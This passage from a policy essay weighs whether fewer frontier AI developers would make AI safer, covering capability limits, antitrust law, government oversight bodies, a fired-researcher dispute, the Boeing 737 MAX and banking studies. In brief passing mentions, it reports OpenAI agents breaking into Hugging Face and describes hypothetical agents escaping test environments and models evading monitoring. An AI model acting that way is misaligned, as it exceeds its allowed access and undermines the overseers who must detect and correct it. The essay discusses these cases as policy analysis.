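Developers could also reduce racing by agreeing on common limits. Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits in November 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Under their proposal, developers would agree on how capable AI may become relative to people, and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They could raise the limits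 as safety methods improved.

The suggested measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify what the first limit would be, who would check that developers comply, or what would happen to those that didn't. If nobody enforces the limit, every developer has the same reason to cut corners as before.

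Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own pretraining figures, but saw three problems with using perplexity as the measure. The first is that it misses what a model learns after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to reward it for solving problems or writing good code. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives scores for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4o and o1 predicted text about equally well but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137, against o3's 149, so a limit based on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

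Kaplan also warned that a developer could easily change its training to make the measured figure look worse while the model stayed just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

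By publishing these figures, OpenAI and Anthropic have shown each other how far along they are. In the race model, revealing rivals' capabilities raises the risk with two teams from 33% to 42%, as the table above shows. But the model leaves out agreements, and real developers can't police a shared limit on something they keep secret. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of the trust an agreement needs. Publishing the figures is probably worthwhile if an enforceable limit follows, but without one, developers may only learn how fast they must move to compete.

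### What rivals are good for

Kaplan's reply also illustrates the case against consolidation. Anthropic had the expertise to find the faults in OpenAI's proposed measure and nothing to lose by publishing them. Forethought calls this kind of competition a race to the top. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that these tests were limited to models that were already public, but a lone developer would have no comparable company to ask for such tests.

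Forethought adds that rivals may build safer models to win customers, if customers want safety and can recognise it. Scher's point about the customers who switched to models that lied makes this part of the argument look weaker.

Competition sometimes helps safety by accident. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it hid the model's written reasoning from users. Pachocki says the main purpose was to avoid pressure to train the reasoning to look presentable, because such training would have made it less useful for monitoring. A secondary purpose was to stop others from using the reasoning to train copies of the model.

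Teams inside a merged organisation could still race one another, but their enmity, in the race model's sense, would probably be lower because colleagues share in one another's success. A chief executive can also order every team to stop, which no one can currently do for the whole industry.

China is a bigger obstacle, because it would still be a rival after a Western merger. Forethought reasons that a country with a longer lead has less need to race, which matches the race model, where the leader's safety level rises in proportion to its lead. Pooling all Western computing power might lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause later. But bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas could slow a merged project, and China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal model weights, or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

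Political pressure could also stop a merged developer from using any time the merger gained to pause. A government that justified the merger as the way to beat China would struggle to explain a pause. Even without a merger, American officials already cite competition with China as a reason not to pause. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "because the Chinese won't pause."

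Suppose that in the race model five American teams and one Chinese team all know one another's capabilities, with µ = 2 and enmity e = 0.5. The chance of disaster is 50%. If the American teams merge and enmity stays the same, it falls to 23%. If the merger alarms China and enmity doubles to 1, it falls only to 42%, so about two-thirds of the benefit disappears. The numbers are invented, but in the model a merger can cut the number of racers from six to two and still leave most of the danger.

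### How far antitrust law stands in the way

The four executives Grace names might break American law simply by agreeing to pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But if an agreement fixes prices, divides markets or restricts output, they usually condemn it without this weighing. An agreement to delay new models looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output.

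Felstead examines how the law would treat a scheme for frontier developers that Alaga and Schuett (2023) designed in *Coordinated Pausing*. When tests show that a model has dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models. The other developers hear about it and pause similar work too, until everyone has adequate precautions. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The legal risk depends on how developers arrange the pause.

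| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause when any of them fails the tests | Considerable, because it looks like an agreement to restrict output |
| Each developer makes a separate agreement with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | Uncertain, though independent and objective tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason |
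| A law or regulation requires the pause | None |

Kaplan says OpenAI's proposal would have each developer adopt common limits individually. That puts it close to the first row, where the legal risk is low. A binding contract with penalties would move it to the second row. Antitrust law therefore gives developers the most freedom to adopt the kind of limit they can most easily abandon when a rival pulls ahead.

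Antitrust law is less of an obstacle to other kinds of cooperation, such as joint safety testing or telling one another about accidents, because courts would more likely judge them by the rule of reason. But legal uncertainty can deter developers even when they would win in court. Felstead suggests several remedies. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a law on joint research, requires courts to judge qualifying collaborations by the rule of reason and limits the damages they can face. It excludes agreements to restrict output, so Congress would have to amend it to cover safety pauses. Congress could also create an exemption like the one it gave in 2015 to companies that share information about cyberattacks.

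Regulators could act sooner. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and they could issue new ones that cover AI safety. Andrew Ferguson, who voted against the withdrawal, now chairs the commission. Developers can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a particular plan before they carry it out.

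Merging wouldn't free developers from antitrust law either, because Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits anticompetitive mergers. A merger between OpenAI and Anthropic would end their competition on price and quality as well as speed, whereas a safety pause could leave them competing on price and quality. A pause required by law would carry no antitrust risk and could bind all five American developers, but Axios reported in September that the Trump administration had largely resisted binding AI rules.

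## Can regulators and auditors watch a few developers better than many?

Someone has to check that developers obey a pause, a capability limit or a safety law. Supporters of consolidation expect this to be easier with fewer developers, much as a food inspector gets to know one central kitchen better than twenty school kitchens. Regulators and auditors could spend more expert hours on each developer and get deeper access to its models. Supporters also expect that the most careless developers would have left the field, and that it would be clear who was responsible when something went wrong.

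The policy researcher Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that frontier development is already fairly visible to the law because so few companies do it, and that governments can therefore oversee it "without a massive near-term boost in state capacity". But Ball was describing a field with several developers. If several is already few enough to oversee, going from five to one may not make oversight much easier.

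### Who does the watching

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside a government department, and its American counterpart both test frontier models before release. The American body was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the Trump administration replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in its name. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

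| | AISI (Britain) | CAISI (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £66 million | About $15 million |
| Technical staff | Over 100 | Fewer than a third of AISI's total staff |
| Developers | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, among others | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |

The American list comes from Axios. Its *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined the list, which already included two developers with agreements from 2024. Meta, one of the five American frontier developers, was not on it.

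Legislators have also aimed their rules at a small number of companies.

| Law | Developers covered | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Those with yearly revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a safety framework, report on new models, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
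| New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027 | Much the same | Similar, but with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
| EU AI Act, duties for models with "systemic risk", in force since August 2025 | Those with a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, in most cases | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the weights | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

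All five American frontier developers have enough revenue to fall under California's full duties, and probably only a handful of other companies do. The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower and has no revenue test, so it covers more developers, but still perhaps only a dozen or two.

### More hours for each developer

If CAISI divides $15 million among five developers, it has $3 million for each. If the five merged, it would have $15 million for the one that remained. A bigger budget would achieve the same thing without a merger. The think tank IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it, which would give it nearly $17 million for each of the five. The administration requested $27 million for the financial year that began in October 2026.

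The merger would also help overseers less than it seems to. Much of their work doesn't depend on how many developers there are. IFP budgets $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, and $13.7 million for monitoring the field and running the tests. Once CAISI has a test for whether a model helps people make biological weapons, it can run the test on any developer's model. And a merged developer with five times the staff and experiments would need more watching than any of its predecessors.

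Testing hours matter, and they may matter more in future. AISI warned in July that cheap tests can understate how dangerous a model is at hacking, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (summarized in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). But a shortage of hours isn't stopping AISI from finding faults today. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Its staff needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then the newest ChatGPT. AISI reports the faults it finds to developers, who try to fix them, but it can't force them to.

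### Deeper access

AISI's researchers see the leading models when they are finished or nearly finished, but don't learn how developers train them. American testers can get more in one respect, since developers may give them models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. They negotiated this access with several developers at once. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that about 40 experts who met in May still had no shared definition of what access an outside evaluator should have. With one developer, testers would have only one agreement to negotiate, but a law could set the terms of access for all developers.

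Having few companies to regulate doesn't guarantee a law that binds them. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie points out that Britain's Labour Party promised in 2024 to bring in binding rules for "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, and urges the government to keep that promise. It has not yet done so, and AISI still depends on the companies' goodwill.

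That goodwill lapsed temporarily in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The administration reversed its request in October, and AISI regained access after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

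The White House put a foreign overseer's access to frontier AI at risk by making a request to only two companies. If there had been only one frontier developer, its refusal alone would have been enough to cut off that access. Consolidation can make access easier for an overseer whose government has leverage over the remaining developer, and harder for all other overseers.

### Which developers disappear

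Removing the most careless developer could greatly reduce weakest-link risks, where one failure does the full harm. Suppose four developers each have a 5% chance of such a failure and a fifth has a 30% chance. The chance that at least one fails is 43%. Closing the fifth developer lowers that chance to 19%, while closing one of the other four lowers it only to 40%.

Which developers leave therefore matters much more than how many leave. Rising costs and mergers push out developers that run short of money, and those may be the careful ones. Merging the careless developer into a careful one might spread good habits or bad ones. If a regulator could make the careless developer as careful as the others, the risk would fall to 23% with all five still in business, which is most of the reduction that closing it would achieve.

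American consolidation may not reach the developers that are hardest to oversee. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported in August that the planned US security review would cover only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. It would therefore leave out Chinese open-weight models.

### Who answers for a failure

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and reported it to the police. As Nolan reported, OpenAI took days longer to connect the attack with its own tests. If only one organisation had been able to build such agents, Hugging Face would have known which developer to contact. But OpenAI's delay matters most here, and having no rivals wouldn't have helped it notice what its own models were doing. A duty to report incidents helps whether there are few developers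 or many, and the administration's AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)).

Responsibility can be just as unclear on the government's side. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which stayed offline for several weeks. It then got OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. An executive order had promised a voluntary process for sharing models 30 days before release, but OpenAI executives said the process did not exist yet (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*). Altman told staff that a limited release was "not our preferred long term model" (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)).

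This is good evidence that a government can control a few developers quickly, but poor evidence that it can do so wisely. Transformer reports that CAISI, the office with the technical experts, had little influence on these decisions, which came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and in June it stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for the models in question list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI.

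### The White House accord

The administration's main attempt at regular oversight is an accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. That covers all five American frontier developers and the leading maker of AI chips. The accord is voluntary and provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At first it had no dates. In December the companies agreed to the following, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

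- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The commitments set no deadline for auditors to finish their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive no report for a year and still have kept its promise. The White House has considered making the commitments binding (Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

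The accord gives some support to the case for a small field, because six signatories were few enough for officials to gather in one meeting and agree on common dates. It doesn't show that one signatory would be better than six, and for auditors one would probably be worse. An auditor that loses a client by writing a harsh report has five other possible clients if there are six developers, but none if there is only one.

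Ball proposes a stronger arrangement, in which the government would license several private bodies to set standards and certify developers. Developers that chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The private bodies would compete, and developers might pick the most lenient, so Ball includes safeguards against this. A draft bill in Congress took up a similar idea. It would have required frontier developers to have a licensed auditor, but not to follow the auditor's recommendations.

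### When the overseer needs the developer

Regulatory capture happens when an overseer starts to serve the interests of the companies it oversees. Bribery is one cause, but dependence is more common. Officials may need a company's products, information or goodwill, and the fewer alternatives they have, the more they stand to lose by offending it.

Britain offers a mild example. In October the government announced an extra £120 million for AISI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists, in the same package, up to £200 million in free use of OpenAI and Anthropic models for a new government laboratory working on biological threats. That is about three times AISI's usual yearly budget, and AISI tests both companies' models. The laboratory is separate from AISI, and there is no sign that AISI has been lenient with either company. But outsiders would struggle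 to tell, because AISI keeps much of its research private. Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that it had waited almost two months for AISI to confirm a meeting. Having two donors does mean Britain could turn to one if it fell out with the other.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tests whether a government will punish a developer it needs. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and in March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which effectively blacklisted it. Two months later, after Anthropic had announced its unusually capable Mythos model, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation and use Anthropic's new models (Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's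 heavy hand* (2026)).

Even with four American rivals to buy from, the government found its penalty inconvenient within weeks. If Anthropic had been the only frontier developer, blacklisting it would have meant giving up frontier AI. This supports the worry that some penalties become too disruptive to impose after consolidation. Regulators could still issue fines, but a regulator whose strongest threat is a fine has less power than one that can take a product off the market.

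The dispute also shows why being easy to punish isn't always good for safety. The Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits, and the existence of other suppliers made that easier. A lone private developer might have held out for those limits, but a project merged with the state could hardly have done so. The courts have disagreed about the penalty. In August a federal court in California found a parallel designation unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

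### Rivals as a yardstick

An overseer often can't tell how safe a developer could reasonably be, because the developer knows far more about its own systems. Comparing the developer with similar companies partly solves this problem. The economist Andrei Shleifer's *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985) shows how a regulator can set the price a local monopoly may charge by looking at the costs of similar monopolies elsewhere. A company that wastes money then can't justify a higher price by claiming the waste was unavoidable.

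The same approach could work for AI safety. If four developers notice within an hour that an agent has escaped its test environment and a fifth takes three days, the regulator knows that three days is too long. A sole developer that took three days could claim that nobody can do better. AISI already runs the same tests on different companies' models. For instance, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have both attempted its 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network.

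A regulator needs only a few developers to make useful comparisons, but comparing them won't reveal a bad habit they all share. The regulator would lose little if the number of developers fell from ten to five, but if only one of two remained, it would have nothing current to compare that developer against.

### Staff who object

Employees often know about problems long before any regulator does. Whether they speak up depends partly on where else they could work.

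On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust", saying that an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three also wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

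Without the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell which account is right. On either account, the episode shows that outside evaluators rely on people whom the developer can dismiss, and that having four large American rivals didn't stop OpenAI from doing so. Rivals can make dismissal less frightening, because a safety researcher whom OpenAI fires can apply to Anthropic or Google DeepMind. If there were only one project, losing the job would mean losing any chance to work on the most capable models, and many people would keep quiet to avoid that. This seems likely, but the dismissals don't prove it, since nobody has compared how often staff speak up in fields with more and fewer developers.

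Overseers recruit from the developers too. AISI's staff include former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of them turned down pay packages worth millions to join AISI, where salaries below the senior ranks are at most £145,000. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic who sold his stake after joining. In a field with several developers, a former OpenAI researcher can test Anthropic's models without judging old colleagues. If there were only one project, an overseer would have to recruit most of its experts from that project or do without people who had recently built a frontier model.

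### Boeing's 737 MAX

Aircraft manufacturing shows where this dependence can lead. Boeing is the only American maker of large passenger jets, and Airbus is its only major rival. Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor.

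*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the checking of the aircraft to Boeing employees. They were supposed to represent the FAA's interests while Boeing paid them. In a simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the flight-control software MCAS activated wrongly, although the safety assessment assumed about four. Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf knew of this and didn't tell the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived possible undue pressure. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging.

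After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix the software. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. In 2021 the Justice Department agreed to defer prosecuting Boeing for fraud in return for $2.5 billion. Less than a tenth of that was a criminal fine, and most of the rest was compensation for airlines.

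The FAA had a large staff, decades of experience and the legal power to ground aircraft, and AISI and CAISI can't match any of these. It was still captured, even though it had essentially one big domestic manufacturer to watch. The case doesn't clearly favor having more manufacturers, because the committee blamed part of the haste on competition from Airbus, whose new A320neo was winning orders. An industry with only two large manufacturers therefore had both a captured regulator and a race. Flying also became much safer over the decades in which the number of large-jet makers fell to two. Better engines, pilot training and accident investigation explain much of that improvement, but it does show that a concentrated industry can be very safe.

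China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, European regulators a day later, and the FAA the day after that. Foreign regulators could act without American permission because the aircraft were landing at their airports. AISI has no such power over a model that an American company has not yet released, and can test it only if the company agrees.

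## Are concentrated banking systems safer?

Banking provides dozens of histories to learn from, compared with one for aircraft manufacturing, because some countries have had a handful of banks and others thousands, and many of both kinds have had crises. In the late 1980s and 1990s, the three largest banks held 19% of banking assets in the United States, 58% in Canada and 100% in Togo. If consolidation makes failures rarer but larger, countries with a few big banks should have had fewer but more damaging systemic crises, meaning crises that disable a large part of the banking system.

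### How often crises happen

The best-known evidence that concentration helps comes from Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine's *Bank Concentration and Fragility* (2007), which covers 69 countries from 1980 to 1997 and counts 47 systemic crises. An episode counted as a systemic crisis if the government took emergency measures such as freezing deposits, if it nationalised banks on a large scale, if bad loans reached 10% of banking assets, or if the rescue cost at least 2% of GDP. The paper estimates how the yearly chance of a crisis starting depended on concentration, measured as the three largest banks' share of assets. It controls for economic growth, inflation, interest rates, income per person and several other differences between countries.

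Beck and colleagues found that crises were less common in concentrated banking systems. The average chance of a crisis starting was about 4% a year, and a rise in concentration of one standard deviation (about 21 percentage points) lowered it by about one percentage point. If that rise were permanent, a country would go from a crisis about every 25 years to one about every 33. The result held when they left out small countries or sub-Saharan Africa, and when they used concentration at the start of the period, which later crises couldn't have affected.

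*Bank Concentration and Crises*, an earlier NBER version of the research covering 70 countries, found some evidence that the benefit was weaker at high levels of concentration. The later version instead found that the benefit appeared once the three largest banks held more than about 35% of assets and stayed roughly the same above that. Neither version provides much evidence about monopoly, because a country where three banks hold all the assets doesn't have a monopoly.

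Beck and colleagues also found that competition made crises less likely. Crises were more common where regulators rejected more applications to open banks and where they restricted what banks could do. Both this and the first result can hold, because concentration and competition are different things. Four banks can compete fiercely if a fifth could easily open, while four hundred may not compete at all if each has a town to itself. The evidence on competition is weaker, since the data on regulation date from 1999, after the crises. Taken at face value, though, it favours a system with a few big banks that newcomers can challenge, whereas a single AI project would have no challengers.

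Concentration might make banking safer because big banks lend to more kinds of borrowers, so one bad harvest or one bankrupt industry is less likely to ruin them. It might also help because supervisors can monitor a few banks more easily than many, and supporters of AI consolidation expect the same advantage for AI regulators. Beck and colleagues tested both explanations by adding rough measures of diversification and ease of supervision to their estimates. If big banks are safer because they are diversified, accounting for diversification should shrink the apparent benefit of concentration.

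Allowing for the size of the economy removed the benefit of concentration, and allowing for the average size of a bank weakened it. Allowing for how easy banks were to monitor, using measures such as the number of banks and the limits on their activities, made little lasting difference. Countries with stricter capital rules or more powerful supervisors didn't have fewer crises either. All of these measures are crude, and Beck and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory. Even so, their study, which people cite most often in favour of concentrated banking, provides no support for the idea that concentrated systems are safer because they are easier to monitor, the mechanism that matters most to the argument about AI.

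Other research also casts doubt on whether diversification makes large banks safer. *Size, Charter Value and Risk in Banking* (De Nicoló, 2000) compared publicly traded banks in 21 industrialised countries and found that in most of them, insolvency risk rose with bank size. Either large banks gained nothing from diversification, or they offset the gain by taking more risk. *Bank Consolidation, Internationalization, and Conglomeration* (De Nicoló, Bartholomew and colleagues, 2004) studied large banks in about 90 countries and found that highly concentrated systems had a higher potential for systemic risk between 1993 and 2000. This link grew stronger towards the end of the period.

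Both findings can be true. De Nicoló and colleagues measured how fragile the largest banks were, while Beck and colleagues counted actual crises. A country's biggest banks can be close to failure for years without a crisis, particularly if everyone expects the government to rescue them.

More recent evidence suggests that the answer depends on how concentrated a country's banking system already is. In *Concentration in the Banking Sector and Financial Stability*, Calice and Leonida (2018) studied 68 countries from 1997 to 2015, a period that includes the global financial crisis. When concentration was low, increasing it made the system more stable by raising profits, which banks can use to absorb losses. When concentration was already high, increasing it made the system more fragile, partly because monitoring got worse. At intermediate levels, the effects cancelled out.

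Another reason was the cost of credit. A bank with few rivals can charge higher interest, and borrowers who pay more need riskier ventures to make the loan worthwhile, so more of them default. But the bank also earns more from the borrowers who do repay. *Competition and stability in the European Union banking sector* (Ferreira, 2023) describes a model by Martinez-Miera and Repullo in which the effect of the extra defaults is stronger in very concentrated markets and the effect of the extra income is stronger in very competitive ones, so bank failures are least likely somewhere in the middle. This resembles the invented example in which two AI projects were safer than either one or six, though for unrelated reasons.

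The effect may be close to zero in Europe. *The concentration–stability controversy in banking* (2017) covers 25 EU countries from 1998 to 2014 and finds no economically significant effect of concentration on the stability of individual banks or whole countries. It concludes that ordinary mergers are unlikely to do much harm.

### Why the studies disagree

Havránek and Žigraiová, in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, collected 598 estimates from 31 studies of how competition affects financial stability. They found that researchers' definitions of competition and stability systematically influenced the results.

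Many studies measure stability with a z-score, which shows how far a bank is from insolvency. It is the sum of a bank's return and capital, both as percentages of assets, divided by the standard deviation of the return. A bank with 8% capital, a 1% return and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points has a z-score of 3, so its return would have to fall three standard deviations below normal to wipe out its capital. A z-score can't show whether several banks would suffer such losses at once.

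This omission can reverse the answer. Leroy and Lucotte (2015), in *Is there a competition-stability trade-off in European banking?*, studied 54 listed European banks from 2004 to 2013. Competition made each bank more likely to fail, as the traditional theory predicts. They also estimated how short of capital each bank would be in a system-wide financial crisis, and on this measure competition made the system safer. They suggest that banks with valuable market positions try to protect them by spreading their investments, which makes each bank safer but leaves them all with similar investments and so more likely to fail together.

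How researchers measure concentration affects the results just as much. *The impact of market concentration and market power on banking stability* (Herwald, Voigt and Uhde, 2024) examined 3,943 banks in 15 EU countries between 2013 and 2020. It found that concentration made banks less stable, while market power, meaning the ability to charge more than a loan or deposit costs to provide, made them more stable. The two were barely correlated, although economists have often used one as a proxy for the other. Ferreira's own study of 784 EU banks up to 2021 mostly found that competition makes banks fragile, but that result also changed with the measure used. The newest European work therefore hasn't settled whether concentrated banking systems are safer.

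Researchers disagree about when banking crises happened. Beck and colleagues list none in Canada between 1980 and 1997, but *Survival of the Biggest* (Baron, Schularick and Zimmermann, 2023) counts one in the 1980s, when many banks and trust companies in western Canada failed. For the United States, Beck and colleagues record a single crisis from 1980 to 1992, and admit that many people would dispute the dates. Their study includes only 47 crises, so reclassifying a few could affect the results. *Systemic Banking Crises* (Calef, 2020) also points out that the database Beck and colleagues used for bank size covered many countries' banks poorly before 1998.

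Baron and colleagues have the longest record, with the accounts of more than 11,000 banks in 17 advanced economies since 1870. They define a crisis as an unusually large fall in bank lending relative to GDP, and call a system dominated by large banks if the five largest hold at least half of all assets. They tried several definitions of a crisis and several periods, and the effect of concentration on how often crises happened was always close to zero. They reported the same result when they presented the study again in March 2026.

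For rich countries with large banks, where frontier AI developers also operate, this evidence deserves more weight than the 1980–1997 study. Concentration may make banking crises somewhat rarer, but the effect is too small or too variable for researchers to find reliably.

### How much damage crises do

Baron and colleagues did find a difference in severity. In systems dominated by large banks, GDP per person two years after a crisis began was about 6% lower than it would otherwise have been, compared with 4% lower in other systems. After five years the gap had widened, with shortfalls of 5% and 2%. The evidence for this gap is moderate, because the estimates are imprecise and a difference as large as the five-year one would appear by chance up to one time in ten.

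If a crisis costs two and a half times as much in a concentrated banking system, crises must be 60% less frequent there for the expected cost to be the same. In the most favourable estimate, from Beck and colleagues, crises become about a quarter less frequent when concentration rises by 21 percentage points.

Beck and colleagues also found no sign that concentrated systems had costlier crises. But they included countries that had no crisis and entered their cost as zero, so their result combines how often crises happen with how bad they are. They also measured cost largely by what the government spent, and a country can lose a lot of output in a crisis that costs its treasury little. Baron and colleagues compared lost output among countries that had crises, which is closer to what severity means here.

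Part of the explanation may be that large banks behave worse when they dominate. In concentrated systems, the five largest banks' lending grew about 4.6 percentage points a year faster than other banks' in the years before a crisis, while in less concentrated systems it grew 3.7 points slower. Large banks also let their capital fall further before crises. Since 1945, the five largest have accounted for about three-quarters of the growth in lending before crises and nearly all of the fall afterwards.

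About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933, and no Canadian bank did, which at first seems to show the opposite. Most of the American banks were small, and many states stopped them from opening branches, so they lent mainly to local farms and businesses. When farm prices collapsed, thousands of banks failed for the same reason. Baron and colleagues acknowledge that these small failures did serious harm to the wider economy.

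But Canada's record may be less impressive than its lack of bank failures suggests. In the Depression, its fall in lending and its bank shareholders' losses were both nearly the worst of the 17 countries. Baron and colleagues cite research that attributes the lack of failures to implicit government guarantees and lenient regulators.

Small failures can also do fairly little economic damage. More than 1,600 American banks failed or needed government help between 1980 and 1994, and the economy grew in most of those years.

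Canada's big banks came through 2008 with little damage, while the American government had to rescue several of its own. Officials had been fairly relaxed about bank mergers before the crisis. A 2001 report published by the Bank for International Settlements said one could argue that shocks had become less likely to turn into systemic events over the previous decade, partly because banks now operated in more places, which may have resulted largely from consolidation. The worst financial crisis since the 1930s began six years later. The quiet decade had been weak evidence that a crisis was unlikely, and ten generations of AI models without a failure would be similarly weak evidence that an AI failure was unlikely.

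### Shared losses

Banks lend to one another and hold similar investments, so they share losses even without merging. This can make failures both rarer and larger, as a small example shows.

Suppose two banks have each lent 100 and have capital of 8, so each fails if it loses more than 8. In a given year, each bank has an 8% chance of losing 10 and a 2% chance of losing 30, independently of the other. If each bank bears its own losses, each has a 10% chance of failing. If they instead split all losses equally, both survive when one loses 10 and the other loses nothing, because each pays 5. But if either bank loses 30, each pays at least 15 and both fail. Both also fail if each loses 10 in the same year.

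| | Banks bear their own losses | Banks split all losses |
|---|---|---|
| A given bank fails | 10% | 4.6% |
| At least one bank fails | 19% | 4.6% |
| Both banks fail | 1% | 4.6% |

Splitting losses cuts each bank's risk by more than half but makes a collapse of the whole system almost five times as likely. Merging the two banks would have the same effect, because the merged bank would have capital of 16 and would fail in the same years as the two banks that split losses.

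Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how harm grows with the share of the system that fails. If harm is proportional to that share, splitting losses cuts average harm from 10% of the maximum to 4.6%. If harm rises with the square of the share, splitting losses still helps slightly, cutting average harm from 5.5% to 4.6%. If harm rises with the cube, splitting losses increases average harm from 3.25% to 4.6%.

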